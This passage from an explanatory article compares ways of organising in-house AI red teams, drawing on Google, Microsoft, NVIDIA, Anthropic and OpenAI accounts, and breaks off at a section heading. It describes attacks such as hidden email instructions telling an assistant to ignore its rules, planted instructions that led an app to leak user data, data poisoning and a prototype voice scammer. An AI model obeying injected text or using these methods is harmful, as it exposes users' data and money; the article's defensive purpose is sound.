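# How organisations structure in-house AI red teams: dedicated, embedded, hybrid and existing-team models

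## What an in-house AI red team does and four ways to place it

AI red teaming means attacking or provoking an AI system to find harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour. The red team plays the part of a hostile or careless user, while the blue team builds and runs the defences. An organisation that wants its own staff to do this work can set up a dedicated team, embed them in product teams, combine the two, or use its existing security and safety departments. Hardly anyone has compared these arrangements directly. Most of the evidence comes from company accounts, from interviews and from older fields, such as the military and software verification, that faced a similar choice.

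### From wargames to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop wargame that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The term later broadened, and the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) applies it to almost any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, including devil's advocates. The report also treats whom a red team reports to as part of the method. One of the oldest teams it examined, a Navy programme from the early 1970s that looked for weaknesses in missile submarines, answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's own management. The US Army removed designated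 red-team posts from its divisions in September 2025, after what Garri Hendell, in The Forge's *Farewell US Army's red team, long live red teaming*, describes as a loss of institutional support.

Computer security took up the practice early. Majumdar and colleagues date the National Security Agency's first red teams to the 1980s and the related term "tiger team" to the 1990s, but that term is older. A first-hand account on Multicians, a website about the Multics time-sharing computer system, describes a tiger team from the US Air Force and the research organisation MITRE that tried to break Multics in about 1972 to 1974 and succeeded. At a meeting afterwards, the attackers handed a developer a slip of paper with that developer's password on it. *Security Test and Evaluation Tools* (Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood, 1974) called the techniques of the day "quite primitive".

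NIST's *red team* glossary entry defines a modern cybersecurity red team as one that shows defenders both what works and what a successful attack would do. An exercise described in WTOP's *America 250* (2026) did both. Multifactor authentication stopped the testers at one key system, but the organisation never noticed the rest of the intrusion, even when the testers tried to set off its defences.

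Red teams still probe a model's security, but generative AI has given them a second task. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how they increasingly try to provoke a model into hateful, pornographic or false answers, because an ordinary user might do the same by accident. Researchers disagree about how new this work is. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming, while Majumdar and colleagues think it has lost too much of the original practice, which questioned plans and assumptions long before there was a finished system to attack.

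### One operation, from scope to retest

Suppose an airline runs a customer-service chatbot that answers questions about fares and refunds and can look up a booking. This example follows the procedure in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), which divides a red-teaming operation into 15 steps. An operation is one bounded exercise with a target, a scope and a report.

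After someone proposes the operation and management approves it, the testers collect system diagrams and find out who supplies the language model, which other systems its output reaches, what permissions its plug-ins hold and what filters already exist. The scope covers the whole product, including the model. This matters for the airline because a model that only chats can embarrass the company, while one that writes database queries might let a stranger into the bookings. Before attacking, the testers also decide whom to alert if they find something serious.

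Next they write down what could go wrong and how an attacker might cause it. A customer might read another passenger's itinerary, or the bot might promise a refund that the fare rules forbid. Air Canada was liable in 2024 for a similar error, an incorrect claim by its support chatbot. The testers start with individual prompts, then attack the system as a whole. Automated tools help, but on their own they measure only prompt-level risk, so people also attack by hand. For example, a tester might pose as a travel agent, ask the bot to "confirm" a booking under a common surname, and get a stranger's flight details back. The tester saves the exchange and takes screenshots so that someone can repeat the attack later.

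The testers report a leak like that to the builders at once. Less serious findings can wait for the report, which gives the conditions each attack needed, the actual prompts and responses, why the testers counted it as a success, and whether the airline's operators noticed it. The manager in charge of the chatbot's development checks the report for factual errors, then writes a final version that adds the likely harm to the business.

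The same manager plans the fix. The airline might switch off booking lookups as an emergency measure. A lasting repair would make the booking system itself refuse any request from a customer who has not logged in, regardless of what the bot sends. Language models do not give the same answer every time, so the Japan AI Safety Institute also recommends overlapping defences, with filters on the model's inputs and outputs. For the same reason, a single refusal is weak evidence that the fix works, and a retest has to replay the saved attack more than once and in different wordings. Majumdar and colleagues add that someone must check whether the fix has caused a new problem. For example, the bot might now refuse to tell passengers about their own flights. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is only for show if nobody tracks findings and verifies repairs.

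In practice, the work is less tidy. Before the public saw GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about tax, benefits and visas, colleagues from across government tried to break it, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Later that year, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) described new safeguards and expert help but acknowledged that jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its restrictions, was still possible. Its builders kept monitoring the system in use. By March 2026, two public pilots had brought in more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

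### Why placement is a real question

One department rarely has all the skills for this work, so the organisation usually can't just give it the job. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks for someone who knows attacks on AI and, where needed, conventional security testing. It also recommends data scientists and experts in the system's subject, which for a medical product might mean doctors, pharmacists and lawyers. The airline needs someone who knows the fare rules to judge whether a refund promise is correct. Company employees tend to know how models work, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that they may have little training in the languages, cultures, law or ethics that bear on harmful content.

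The faults also belong to different departments. Security handles a leaked itinerary. An abusive reply would normally go to trust and safety, the staff who deal with harmful content and misuse, and a false promise goes to customer service or the lawyers. Each of these groups can claim part of red teaming and reasonably think that another group is handling the rest.

Red teaming also needs to be repeated as a system changes. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testing again when someone changes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any customer input), updates the model's parameters, or adds or alters security measures. A new tool also calls for retesting, since a plug-in with excessive permissions can turn a harmless answer into a harmful action. Yet in the Institute's own procedure, the red team disbands once management has approved the improvement plan,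 before any retest. This may be enough for a single operation, but a chatbot whose builders rewrite its instructions every few weeks needs testers who stay in place and are told about each change.

The Defense Science Board found that military red teams failed when the bureaucracy "captured" them, and also when they were so far removed from the work that people saw them as sideline critics. It described this as a trade-off between independence and interaction. Deciding where to put AI testers partly means deciding how to balance the two.

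### Four arrangements, told apart by four tests

A dedicated team is a standing team that mainly does AI red teaming and reports outside the product groups it tests. Google and Microsoft both have well-known ones. An embedded team works inside a product or model team and shares its daily work. A hybrid combines a central team with testing by product teams, with a rule that sets who tests what. In the existing-team model, security, trust and safety, or quality staff do AI red teaming alongside their other work.

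The four models differ in whom the testers report to, who pays for them, who picks their targets, and whether testing is their main job. Job titles are a poor guide to which model an organisation has. The following comparison describes each model in its plain form.

| Arrangement | Whom do the testers report to? | Who pays? | Who picks the targets? | Is red teaming their main job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
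| Dedicated team | A manager outside the product groups | A central budget | The team, within its remit | Yes |
| Embedded team | The head of the product or model team | The product or model team | The product head, often together with the testers | Usually |
| Hybrid | Central testers to a central manager, product testers to the product head | Both budgets | A rule divides the systems; each side chooses within its share | Yes in the central team, often not in the product teams |
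| Existing-team model | The head of security, trust and safety, or quality | That department | The department head, who weighs it against other work | No |

Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe most of this range inside technology companies: flagship teams whose only job is to attack, smaller-scale testing throughout product development, and red teamers who belong to Responsible AI, trust and safety or legal departments. Their essay draws on related studies and general observation rather than a survey, and gives no figures for how common each arrangement is.

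The models in the table can overlap. A security department may be as far from the product groups as a dedicated team is, in which case the two differ only in the last column. A tester who sits with the chatbot team may report to the head of security, who also pays the tester's salary. That person is embedded in daily work but has a dedicated team's reporting line, a combination that software engineers recognised long ago.

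### Three kinds of independence

On critical software projects, a separate group often checks whether the program meets its specification and does what its users need. Engineers call this verification and validation, and the standard for it is IEEE 1012. In an explanatory annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) defined the checkers' independence by three parameters: technical, managerial and financial. The current edition is IEEE (2025).

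In the 2004 wording, technical independence requires checkers who took no part in developing the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where practical, because people "too close to the solution" overlook subtle errors. Managerial independence puts responsibility for the checking in an organisation separate from the developers and programme managers. The checkers decide what to examine, which techniques to use and when to do the work, and they deliver their findings without the developers' prior approval. Financial independence gives control of the budget to someone outside the development organisation, so that a late project cannot use up the money for checking it.

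IEEE counts the choice of targets and techniques as part of managerial independence, but deciding what to attack and how is the core of a red teamer's technical judgement. For red teams, it is clearer to define technical independence as the freedom to choose targets and methods, and managerial independence as the freedom to report without the builders' approval. Financial independence is the freedom to spend a budget that the builders do not control.

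An organisation can have one kind of independence without the others. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a study of Space Shuttle software, describes a safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that reported to the centre's director and so was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme. The programme still provided part of the office's funding for this work. The airline's operation has a similar gap. The Japan AI Safety Institute says that whoever plans the attacks must be independent of the development manager, but under its procedure that manager allocates the budget and writes the final report. A red team that followed the procedure exactly would have considerable technical independence, partial managerial independence and little financial independence.

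A tester who sits with the developers but reports to a manager elsewhere resembles what IEEE calls the integrated form. In that form, the checkers work alongside the developers and attend their reviews, which puts some technical independence at risk, but their management and funding stay separate. IEEE also has a form named "embedded", which it rates lowest on technical, managerial and financial independence. Despite the shared name, those checkers do a different job from embedded red teamers, who attack the system. They mainly make sure that developers follow procedure, and they are not tasked with running independent tests. The low rating is a reason to examine embedded red teams closely, but it is not an assessment of them.

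### Outside testers are a separate choice

Organisations can use outside help with any of the four arrangements. Gillespie and colleagues recount that OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Smaller companies may buy red teaming as a service because a team of their own costs too much. OWASP, a security non-profit, now publishes criteria for choosing a vendor. The Japan AI Safety Institute says an organisation that lacks the staff can have a third party plan and carry out the attacks, under a contract that covers confidential information and forbids subcontracting.

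The four tests still apply when an organisation hires outsiders. If the chatbot's product head chooses the firm, sets the scope, pays the bill and receives the only copy of the report, the testers depend heavily on the builders. Being an outsider can also be a matter of degree. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat's builders did later red teaming with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and the AI Security Institute. The AI Security Institute is outside the product team but belongs to the same ministry. The official record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, lists the AI team within Products and Services as the responsible team and the director of Products and Services as the senior owner.

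## The case for a dedicated team outside the product groups

Suppose the airline adds two more AI systems, one that rebooks stranded passengers and one that summarises complaints for staff. Each product group could hire its own tester, but supporters of dedicated teams would put all the testers in one team outside those groups. People who can attack both software and language models are scarce, and they learn from each other. A trick that works on the chatbot may also work on the rebooking tool, and a shared team will remember to try it. The team can also spend a month on a new kind of attack, because it isn't tied to any one product's launch schedule.

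Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA each describe their own team without comparing it with another arrangement. Their accounts are good evidence of how a dedicated team works and what its managers value in it, but much weaker evidence that it finds more faults than the same people would if they worked inside product groups.

### Scarce skills in one place

NVIDIA makes the argument from skills most directly. Its undated introduction to its AI red team describes offensive-security professionals and data scientists who work together under the information security department.

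NVIDIA's team divides an assessment into four phases. It does reconnaissance, looks for ordinary software flaws, tests for weaknesses in the model itself, and then examines harm and abuse, including bias and malicious uses. An attacker might exploit weaknesses in the model by poisoning its training data or working out whose records were in it. NVIDIA acknowledges that an organisation could split the phases between departments, giving the first two to its existing security testers, the third to machine-learning researchers and the fourth to a responsible AI team. It prefers to keep the skills on "the same or adjacent teams" because people learn more that way. As evidence, it points out that its security testers now appear on academic papers and its data scientists are credited with CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. These credits are a real sign that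 each group has learned the other's skills, but they don't show whether NVIDIA's products became safer.

One of NVIDIA's examples shows why it matters to combine model specialists with conventional security testers. Some developers pass a language model's output straight to a Python command that runs text as code. An attacker who can get the model to write malicious code can then run it on the company's server. A model specialist working alone might record only that the model is easy to manipulate, while a conventional security tester might see the dangerous command but not realise that an outsider can control what reaches it.

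*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes a longer attack of this kind by Microsoft's AI Red Team. The testers first used prompts in languages with little training data to make an application reveal its internal Python functions. They then planted instructions in material the model would read, which led it to write a script calling those functions. Running the script gave them private user data. The testers wrote the prompts by hand, and the hard part was seeing how the pieces of the system fitted together.

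### How Google's team works

Google keeps its AI specialists in a dedicated AI Red Team alongside its traditional red team, according to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026). Fabian directs red teaming at Google, so this is a manager's view. The AI team's only mission is to think like the people who attack AI systems, from government hackers to malicious insiders.

The traditional red team and the AI Red Team often work together. Some attacks on AI need access that an outsider wouldn't start with, such as a foothold in an internal system or in the pipeline that produces a model, and the traditional team can help the AI Red Team get it. Fabian and Rosenblatt explain that the teams cooperate because real attackers ignore organisational boundaries and take whichever route is easiest. The cooperation goes back to at least 2023, when Fabian and Crisp gave it a chapter in Google's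 report on the AI Red Team.

Google's AI Red Team also draws on other groups at the company. Threat-intelligence groups tell it what attackers are doing now, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supplies research on new attacks. The team also uses what Trust and Safety's own testers learn about content abuse. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, an older talk by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues, called this a "team of teams" approach. One of the speakers, Mikel Rodriguez, led a combined red and blue team inside DeepMind. The AI Red Team fits the definition of a dedicated team, but it has never been the only group at Google that attacks the company's AI.

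The team begins an exercise by imagining an attacker and deciding who they are, what they can do and what they want. It then works out the steps the attacker would take and checks them against recent research and the places where Google is adding AI, to separate practical attacks from theoretical ones.

Fabian and Rosenblatt report few limits on what the team may target but strict rules of engagement. Testers may attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. They may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. They may never touch real customer data, even when they find a flaw that would expose it, so they create synthetic accounts to attack. The airline could likewise create fake passengers and bookings, so that a tester could prove that the chatbot leaks itineraries without reading a real one.

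The rules also require a detailed log of everything the testers do, which has three uses:

- It leaves a trail that someone can audit later, which protects live systems and data as well as the testers themselves.
- It lets the blue team tell an exercise from a real attack. Otherwise defenders might waste a night chasing colleagues, or dismiss a real intruder as a colleague.
- After the exercise, the two sides compare the log with what the blue team detected, which shows what the defenders missed.

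A team outside the product groups especially needs such a log, because the people defending the product may not have known the exercise was happening.

### Microsoft's record to October 2024

Microsoft's dedicated AI Red Team grew out of earlier red teaming at the company and officially began in 2018. At first it looked for conventional security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024.

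Bullwinkel and colleagues sort those products into models, which customers typically reach through a cloud service, and systems that incorporate a model, such as copilots (AI assistants), plug-ins, and other applications and features. In 2021 the team concentrated on application security. As the products changed in later years, it increasingly tested for harmful content as well. Microsoft describes the team as one of the industry's first red teams to cover both.

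The team uses a five-part threat model to describe such different problems in the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that summarises a user's email.

| Part | What it records | Email assistant example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An assistant that reads and summarises email |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate, who may be hostile or an ordinary user | A scammer |
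| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods, and the steps to reproduce it | An email with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and show a link |
| Weakness | The fault that makes the attack possible | Language models often can't tell instructions from the data they are reading |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The user clicks the link, which steals data or installs malware |

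The threat model can include an actor who means no harm. In one operation, the testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with people such as "a secretary" and "a boss", without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand to look for bias.

The case that shows a complete operation, including the repair, involved an application that used generative AI to process video:

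1. The testers scanned the services behind the application and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video.
2. They wrote a malicious playlist file. A normal playlist tells the software where to fetch each piece of a video, but a malicious one can make it request something else.
3. They sent the file to the service.
4. They watched the service's replies for details of internal resources that outsiders should not be able to see.

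This flaw is a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker who can't reach the internal network gets a server inside it to make the request. It could have given an attacker access to internal resources and greater privileges within the system. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access.

This example is a good argument for testers with skills beyond prompting, because the flaw did not depend on manipulating a model through prompts. It is a weaker argument for a separate AI team, because a competent security department might also have found a flaw of such a familiar type.

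### Knowledge that outlasts a launch

A dedicated team can reuse what it learns. Microsoft's team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit, when the growing number of products made fully manual testing impractical. PyRIT includes sets of prompts, tools that rewrite a prompt in different encodings, automated attack strategies, and tools for scoring the replies. A tester who finds a new technique on one product can add it to the toolkit for a colleague to try on the next.

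*The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security* (Fabian, 2026) recommends building an AI attacker in stages. A red team would first automate one part of an exercise it already runs by hand, such as reconnaissance or moving from one machine to another. Each later exercise would add another module, and a controlling program would connect them. Fabian expects that after a handful of operations the team would have an agent that can simulate a whole attack. This approach, which is advice rather than a reported result, depends on keeping the same team, or at least the same code, from one exercise to the next.

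A team that tests successive models can also spot trends. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) draws on a year of work across four model releases. It concludes that models were improving quickly in cybersecurity and biology but had not reached the point where the company would consider the national security risk substantially higher. A tester who had seen only one of those releases could not have judged how fast abilities were changing from one model to the next.

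Developing new testing methods also takes time that a team trying to release one product may not have. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions, measure only harms that someone has already defined. To find out whether a leading language model could run scams, their team wrote a prompt that assured the model nobody would be hurt and gave it persuasion tactics. They then connected the model to one program that turned its text into realistic speech and another that transcribed the listener's replies. This produced a working prototype of an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation.

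A dedicated team can also take on slower work. Microsoft's testers have been working with Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for conversations with distressed users. The guidelines would be useful for many chatbots, so no single product group has an obvious reason to fund them.

The argument about launch dates rests more on logic than on these accounts, since Fabian and Rosenblatt don't discuss launch pressure. A product head who has promised a release on Friday has a reason to shorten the testing or call a finding minor. A tester with a different manager and a central budget has less reason to go along with either. IEEE's managerial and financial independence are meant to protect testers' judgement and funding in this way. They don't delay the launch, though, so an independent report may still arrive too late to affect it.

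### Where the red teams sit at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company can be hard to classify under a single model. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each have red teamers in more than one part of the organisation.

Anthropic's best-known red team, the Frontier Red Team, tests the limits of what the company's models can do. It is part of the Anthropic Institute, along with teams that study AI's effects on society and the economy. Co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute, which Anthropic announced on 11 March (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An undated job posting, Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*, places the team in the company's Policy organisation instead, but it may predate the move to the Institute. Both placements are outside the product groups, although according to the posting, Anthropic expects the team's researchers to influence decisions about products, safeguards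 and training.

The Institute's stated goal is to tell the public what Anthropic is learning about powerful AI, which is different from testing upcoming releases. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), a job posting from July, describes a separate role attacking the company's products, based in Safeguards, its trust and safety department. The engineer looks for weaknesses ranging from technical flaws to payment fraud and coordinated misuse of accounts, and tries to combine several into one attack. The engineer would mainly do red teaming and report to a manager outside the product groups, but would work in a department with broader duties.

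OpenAI's arrangement has changed more and is harder to determine. Two undated job postings, *Red Team Specialist* for cybersecurity and *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, are for roles in Intelligence and Investigations, a team that detects and counters abuse. The cyber specialist reports findings to colleagues in security, research, product, policy and engineering. The biosafety specialist works with several other groups, including Preparedness, which assesses catastrophic risks. Other researchers attack models to look for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions. According to OpenAI's posting *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, their findings are supposed to influence product launches directly.

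OpenAI changed the management above these groups in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the company's safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and a spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

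OpenAI has specialist testers outside the product groups, but its safety teams share a senior manager with research. That may be acceptable if the main worry is pressure from a product launch. However, researchers build the new models, so a safety team whose reporting line ends with the head of research and safety has less managerial independence from the builders than one whose line ends elsewhere. The postings do not show whether Intelligence and Investigations has the same reporting line.

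These changes also show a weakness in the argument that a dedicated team accumulates knowledge, because some of that knowledge is held by people who may leave. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several departures from safety work, including those of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. When people leave, the team keeps its toolkits and saved attacks but loses much of their judgement.

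### What a separate team costs

A central team can test only so much. Microsoft's figures work out to roughly 20 operations a year, at a company that was adding AI to a large and growing number of products. Anthropic's Institute started with around 30 people divided among three research groups, including the Frontier Red Team, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Longer hours can't fully solve this, because red teamers may see a lot of disturbing material, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say they need ways to step back from it and support for their mental health.

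Automation, the usual answer to the shortage of experts, only partly solves it. PyRIT lets Microsoft's testers try many more attacks than they could type, and repeated runs help them estimate how often a failure occurs, but a person still has to decide what matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models can judge simple cases, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or questions about chemical and biological weapons. Automation therefore saves the most time on the easier judgements, and the harder ones still need experts.

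When a dedicated team arrives late, it is partly because it works in separate operations. If the airline's central team first sees the rebooking tool two weeks before launch, it can still ask for a software update like the one that fixed Microsoft's video application, but it will find it much harder to argue that the tool should never have had permission to cancel tickets. A dedicated team can reduce this problem by joining earlier and returning to test again. For its Phi-3 language models, Microsoft used what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles, in which testers attacked, developers made changes, and the testers attacked again. This works well but takes more of the team's limited time on each product.

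The point at which testing should start is also changing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, places alignment testing at the stage when the company's own staff start using a model, before outside customers get it. A red team that waits for the public launch review, when someone decides whether to release a system, would miss that stage.

Outsiders also know less about the product, which matters because most AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can take actions, according to Fabian and Rosenblatt. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the risk of harm also depends on the use, and is much greater when a language model summarises patient records than when the same model helps with creative writing. Defenders of a dedicated team can answer that real attackers don't know the product's internals either, so testing without that knowledge is realistic.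 Fabian and Rosenblatt think an attacker's mindset matters more than deep technical knowledge, and many attacks on language models don't require an advanced degree.

That answer works well for hostile attacks but poorly for accidents. Someone with an attacker's mindset may get the airline's chatbot to leak a booking, but won't notice that it has misquoted the refund policy unless they know the policy. Fabian also counts knowledge of one's own systems among the defenders' main advantages, and a central team has it only if the builders share what they know. Microsoft's testers bring in subject specialists when they can't assess a reply themselves. The airline's team could borrow someone from the fares department for a week, but it would first have to know that fares were worth testing.

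The most serious drawback is that product teams can ignore the findings. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their team is "tasked only with identifying risks", while product teams develop the fixes. This keeps the red team from having to defend its own fixes and leaves the fixing to people who know the code. The video case shows that the system can work, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many of the faults from those 80 operations the product teams fixed, or how quickly.

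Google's red team writes up its exercises as attack narratives, which show the relevant teams how an attack unfolded and are harder to dismiss than a line in a spreadsheet. But these reports give the testers no authority over the release. Even a senior safety body may have only an advisory role. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

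Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A well-known dedicated team could make that worse if people feel reassured by its existence but don't read its reports. Suppose an airline's testers find that its chatbot leaks an itinerary, but they can report the leak only to the chatbot's product head. Even with a separate budget and manager, they can't stop the release, so they need a way to report to someone who can.

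## The case for red teamers inside product and model teams

Developers settle many important safety questions before there is anything to attack, and a tester who works with them daily can influence the answers. When the airline's developers proposed letting the rebooking tool cancel tickets, an embedded tester could have objected that day, and dropping the permission would have taken only a conversation. Removing it just before launch might mean redoing the screens, the instructions and every test that assumes the tool can cancel.

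This argument is based on how developers work rather than on measured costs, and it doesn't hold for every fault. The flaw in Microsoft's video application was probably about as easy to fix late as early. Early testing saves the most when the fault is in what the system is allowed to do or in the data behind it.

Embedded testers also get ideas for attacks from details that a visiting tester would have to ask about. On the chatbot team, a tester would hear that the refund rules changed last month, that the test database contains real bookings, and that passengers often paste in a whole email instead of asking a question.

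Frequent product changes are another reason to embed red teamers. If developers rewrite a chatbot's instructions every week, it goes through 13 versions in a quarter, and a central team that visits once a quarter tests only one of them. Black Duck, a software-security company, makes a similar argument about conventional software in an undated guide, saying that short development cycles leave a central security group little time to review the software, report faults and retest. It adds that even if the group could assign someone to each project, that person would not know the application well enough, so it is better to enlist the developers. Black Duck has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice does raise the question of who the embedded person should be.

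### Three different jobs

People use "embedded" for at least three jobs. One is a specialist who works in a product team and attacks that team's system full time or nearly full time. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, has used a similar role in conventional application security. Its *Application Security Stable Counterparts* describes security engineers assigned to particular product groups, who reviewed code, advised on which faults to fix first, and helped developers learn to spot risks themselves.

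A double-role engineer, by contrast, builds the product and attacks it in the time left over. People in this double role may not be engineers. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes industry red teaming as increasingly spread across product managers, policy analysts and subject experts as well as AI researchers, and notes that some of them may not know the vocabulary of adversarial prompting.

A security champion is a team member, often a volunteer, who has some security training and calls on specialists for harder problems. In *Security champions*, the UK Health Security Agency requires at least one in every delivery team and doesn't expect them to be experts. One participant interviewed for *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021), who trains champions, said the basic course takes only a few days and is followed by continuous learning on the job. *Collaborative Application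 Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) lists champions and specialists placed in teams as separate practices. It also reports a warning from practitioners that champions must know the limits of their knowledge and when to ask for help.

An airline that says it has "red teamers in every product team" could mean three experienced attackers or three developers who took a short course. Red teaming is the main job only for a placed specialist. A champion who reviews code and answers questions but never attacks the system isn't red teaming.

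### An email agent from design to release and after

Suppose a software company is building an AI agent that reads a user's inbox and can send replies. The agent might obey an instruction hidden in an email and forward the user's contracts to an attacker without the user clicking anything. The email assistant in Microsoft's threat model could only display a scammer's link, which the user still had to click. Putting instructions into material that a model will read is called indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, calls it a threat that Google has to keep working on rather than one it can solve once.

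During design, the embedded tester mostly argues about permissions, such as whether the agent can send replies itself or must leave drafts for the user to approve, and whether it can write to anyone or only to people the user has already contacted. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that everyone involved also agree on what the system must never do. For example, this agent might never be allowed to send text from one conversation to someone outside it. The developers can enforce such a rule in ordinary code, whatever the model writes. Google Workspace has defences of this type, including limits on how an agent may combine its tools and a step where the user confirms an action.

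The tester next asks whose emails the team is collecting to train and test the agent. If they all come from the company's own engineers, they will contain few invoices, few complaints from angry customers and perhaps only one language. The agent could also repeat private messages from its training data in replies to strangers. Majumdar and colleagues warn that attackers can poison training data, and here an attacker might only need to email an address whose mail the company collects. The tester could plant a harmless made-up phrase in the training emails and check later whether the agent repeats it.

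Once a prototype runs, the tester can send it emails with hostile instructions hidden in white text, in an attachment or at the bottom of a long quoted thread, and watch whether the agent obeys. A request like "please send me last month's invoice" is harder to judge, because honest customers send that to an accounts department all day. Someone who works on the product knows which requests are normal and whether a proposed filter would block them.

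Each time the developers add a defence, the tester has to change the attack. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) reports that some Gemini defences worked against basic attacks but became much less effective against attacks that adapted to them. One was spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. An embedded tester sees how a defence works while the developers are still building it, and can start looking for a way around it the same day.

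For the launch review, the tester reports which attacks still work and how often. A useful way to measure a defence is to simulate attacks with it switched on and again with it off, then compare the results, as Gavish says Google does for applications such as Gmail and Docs. The tester also checks that the version of the email agent about to ship has the settings the team tested, and that the company could switch off sending in an emergency without stopping users from reading and searching their mail.

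After release, the tester replays the saved attacks whenever the agent changes, and adds new attacks as they appear. Google keeps a single catalogue of attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports. Its staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates and assign it to an owner. According to Gavish, changing a configuration rule can block a particular attack faster than retraining a model. The email team might add a rule the day an attack is reported and retrain the model later.

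The human testers in Gavish's account belong to specialised teams that coordinate with product teams. The account is good evidence of what the work involves, but it doesn't show that embedded testers would do that work better.

### Majumdar and colleagues on the whole life cycle

Majumdar and colleagues give the fullest argument for involving a red team from the start. To correct the habit of testing only finished systems, they divide a system's life into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The red team asks at inception whether the problem needs AI at all, and at retirement what happens to the remaining data and to other systems that relied on the old one. When the email agent was retired, for example, someone would need to make sure it could no longer access anyone's inbox.

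They call this work macro-level, or system, red teaming. Micro-level red teaming attacks the model itself, and they want each to guide the other. If the design lets the email agent write to strangers, the model's testers should concentrate on getting it to email them. If the testers find that the model obeys instructions in attachments, the team should reconsider whether the agent needs to open attachments.

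This is a good argument for having someone with an attacker's mindset present throughout development, but Majumdar and colleagues present no data on team structures and don't compare embedded testers with a central team. A central team could ask all of their questions if product teams invited it early enough. They also call for policy experts, ethicists and subject specialists, more people than most product teams could employ. They acknowledge that coordinating all this would be difficult and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI.

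Some of the questions are also awkward for an insider. An engineer whose job depends on the email agent is badly placed to argue that the company shouldn't build it. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) recommends that red teamers examine the organisational conditions in which a company builds a model, as well as the model's behaviour. For an embedded tester, that could mean examining their own manager's decisions.

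### The closest company example

Among named companies, Google DeepMind comes closest to describing embedded AI red teaming on its own site, writing that "our internal Gemini team constantly attacks Gemini". The attacks are automated, partly because searching for weaknesses by hand is slow and the models change quickly.

One advantage of working close to a model's developers is that a successful attack can become training material for the next version. Google DeepMind used its automated system to generate effective prompt injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. It reports that this significantly lowered the attacks' success rate without significantly affecting the model's normal performance, although determined attackers might still succeed.

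It is less clear whether this team is fully embedded. The same post credits a specialist Security and Privacy Research team and doesn't say who the people running the attacks report to. They could belong to the model team or to a separate team with unusually good access to it.

Other companies describe more centralised arrangements. Salesforce's *AI Red Teaming* says its Responsible AI & Technology team runs the testing and brings in other employees and outside experts. GitLab's *Security Roles* lists the company's AI Security function directly under the chief information security officer. Embedded AI red teaming may be more common than these accounts suggest, because a company has less reason to publish a page about one tester in a product team than about a named team.

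### Evidence from security champions

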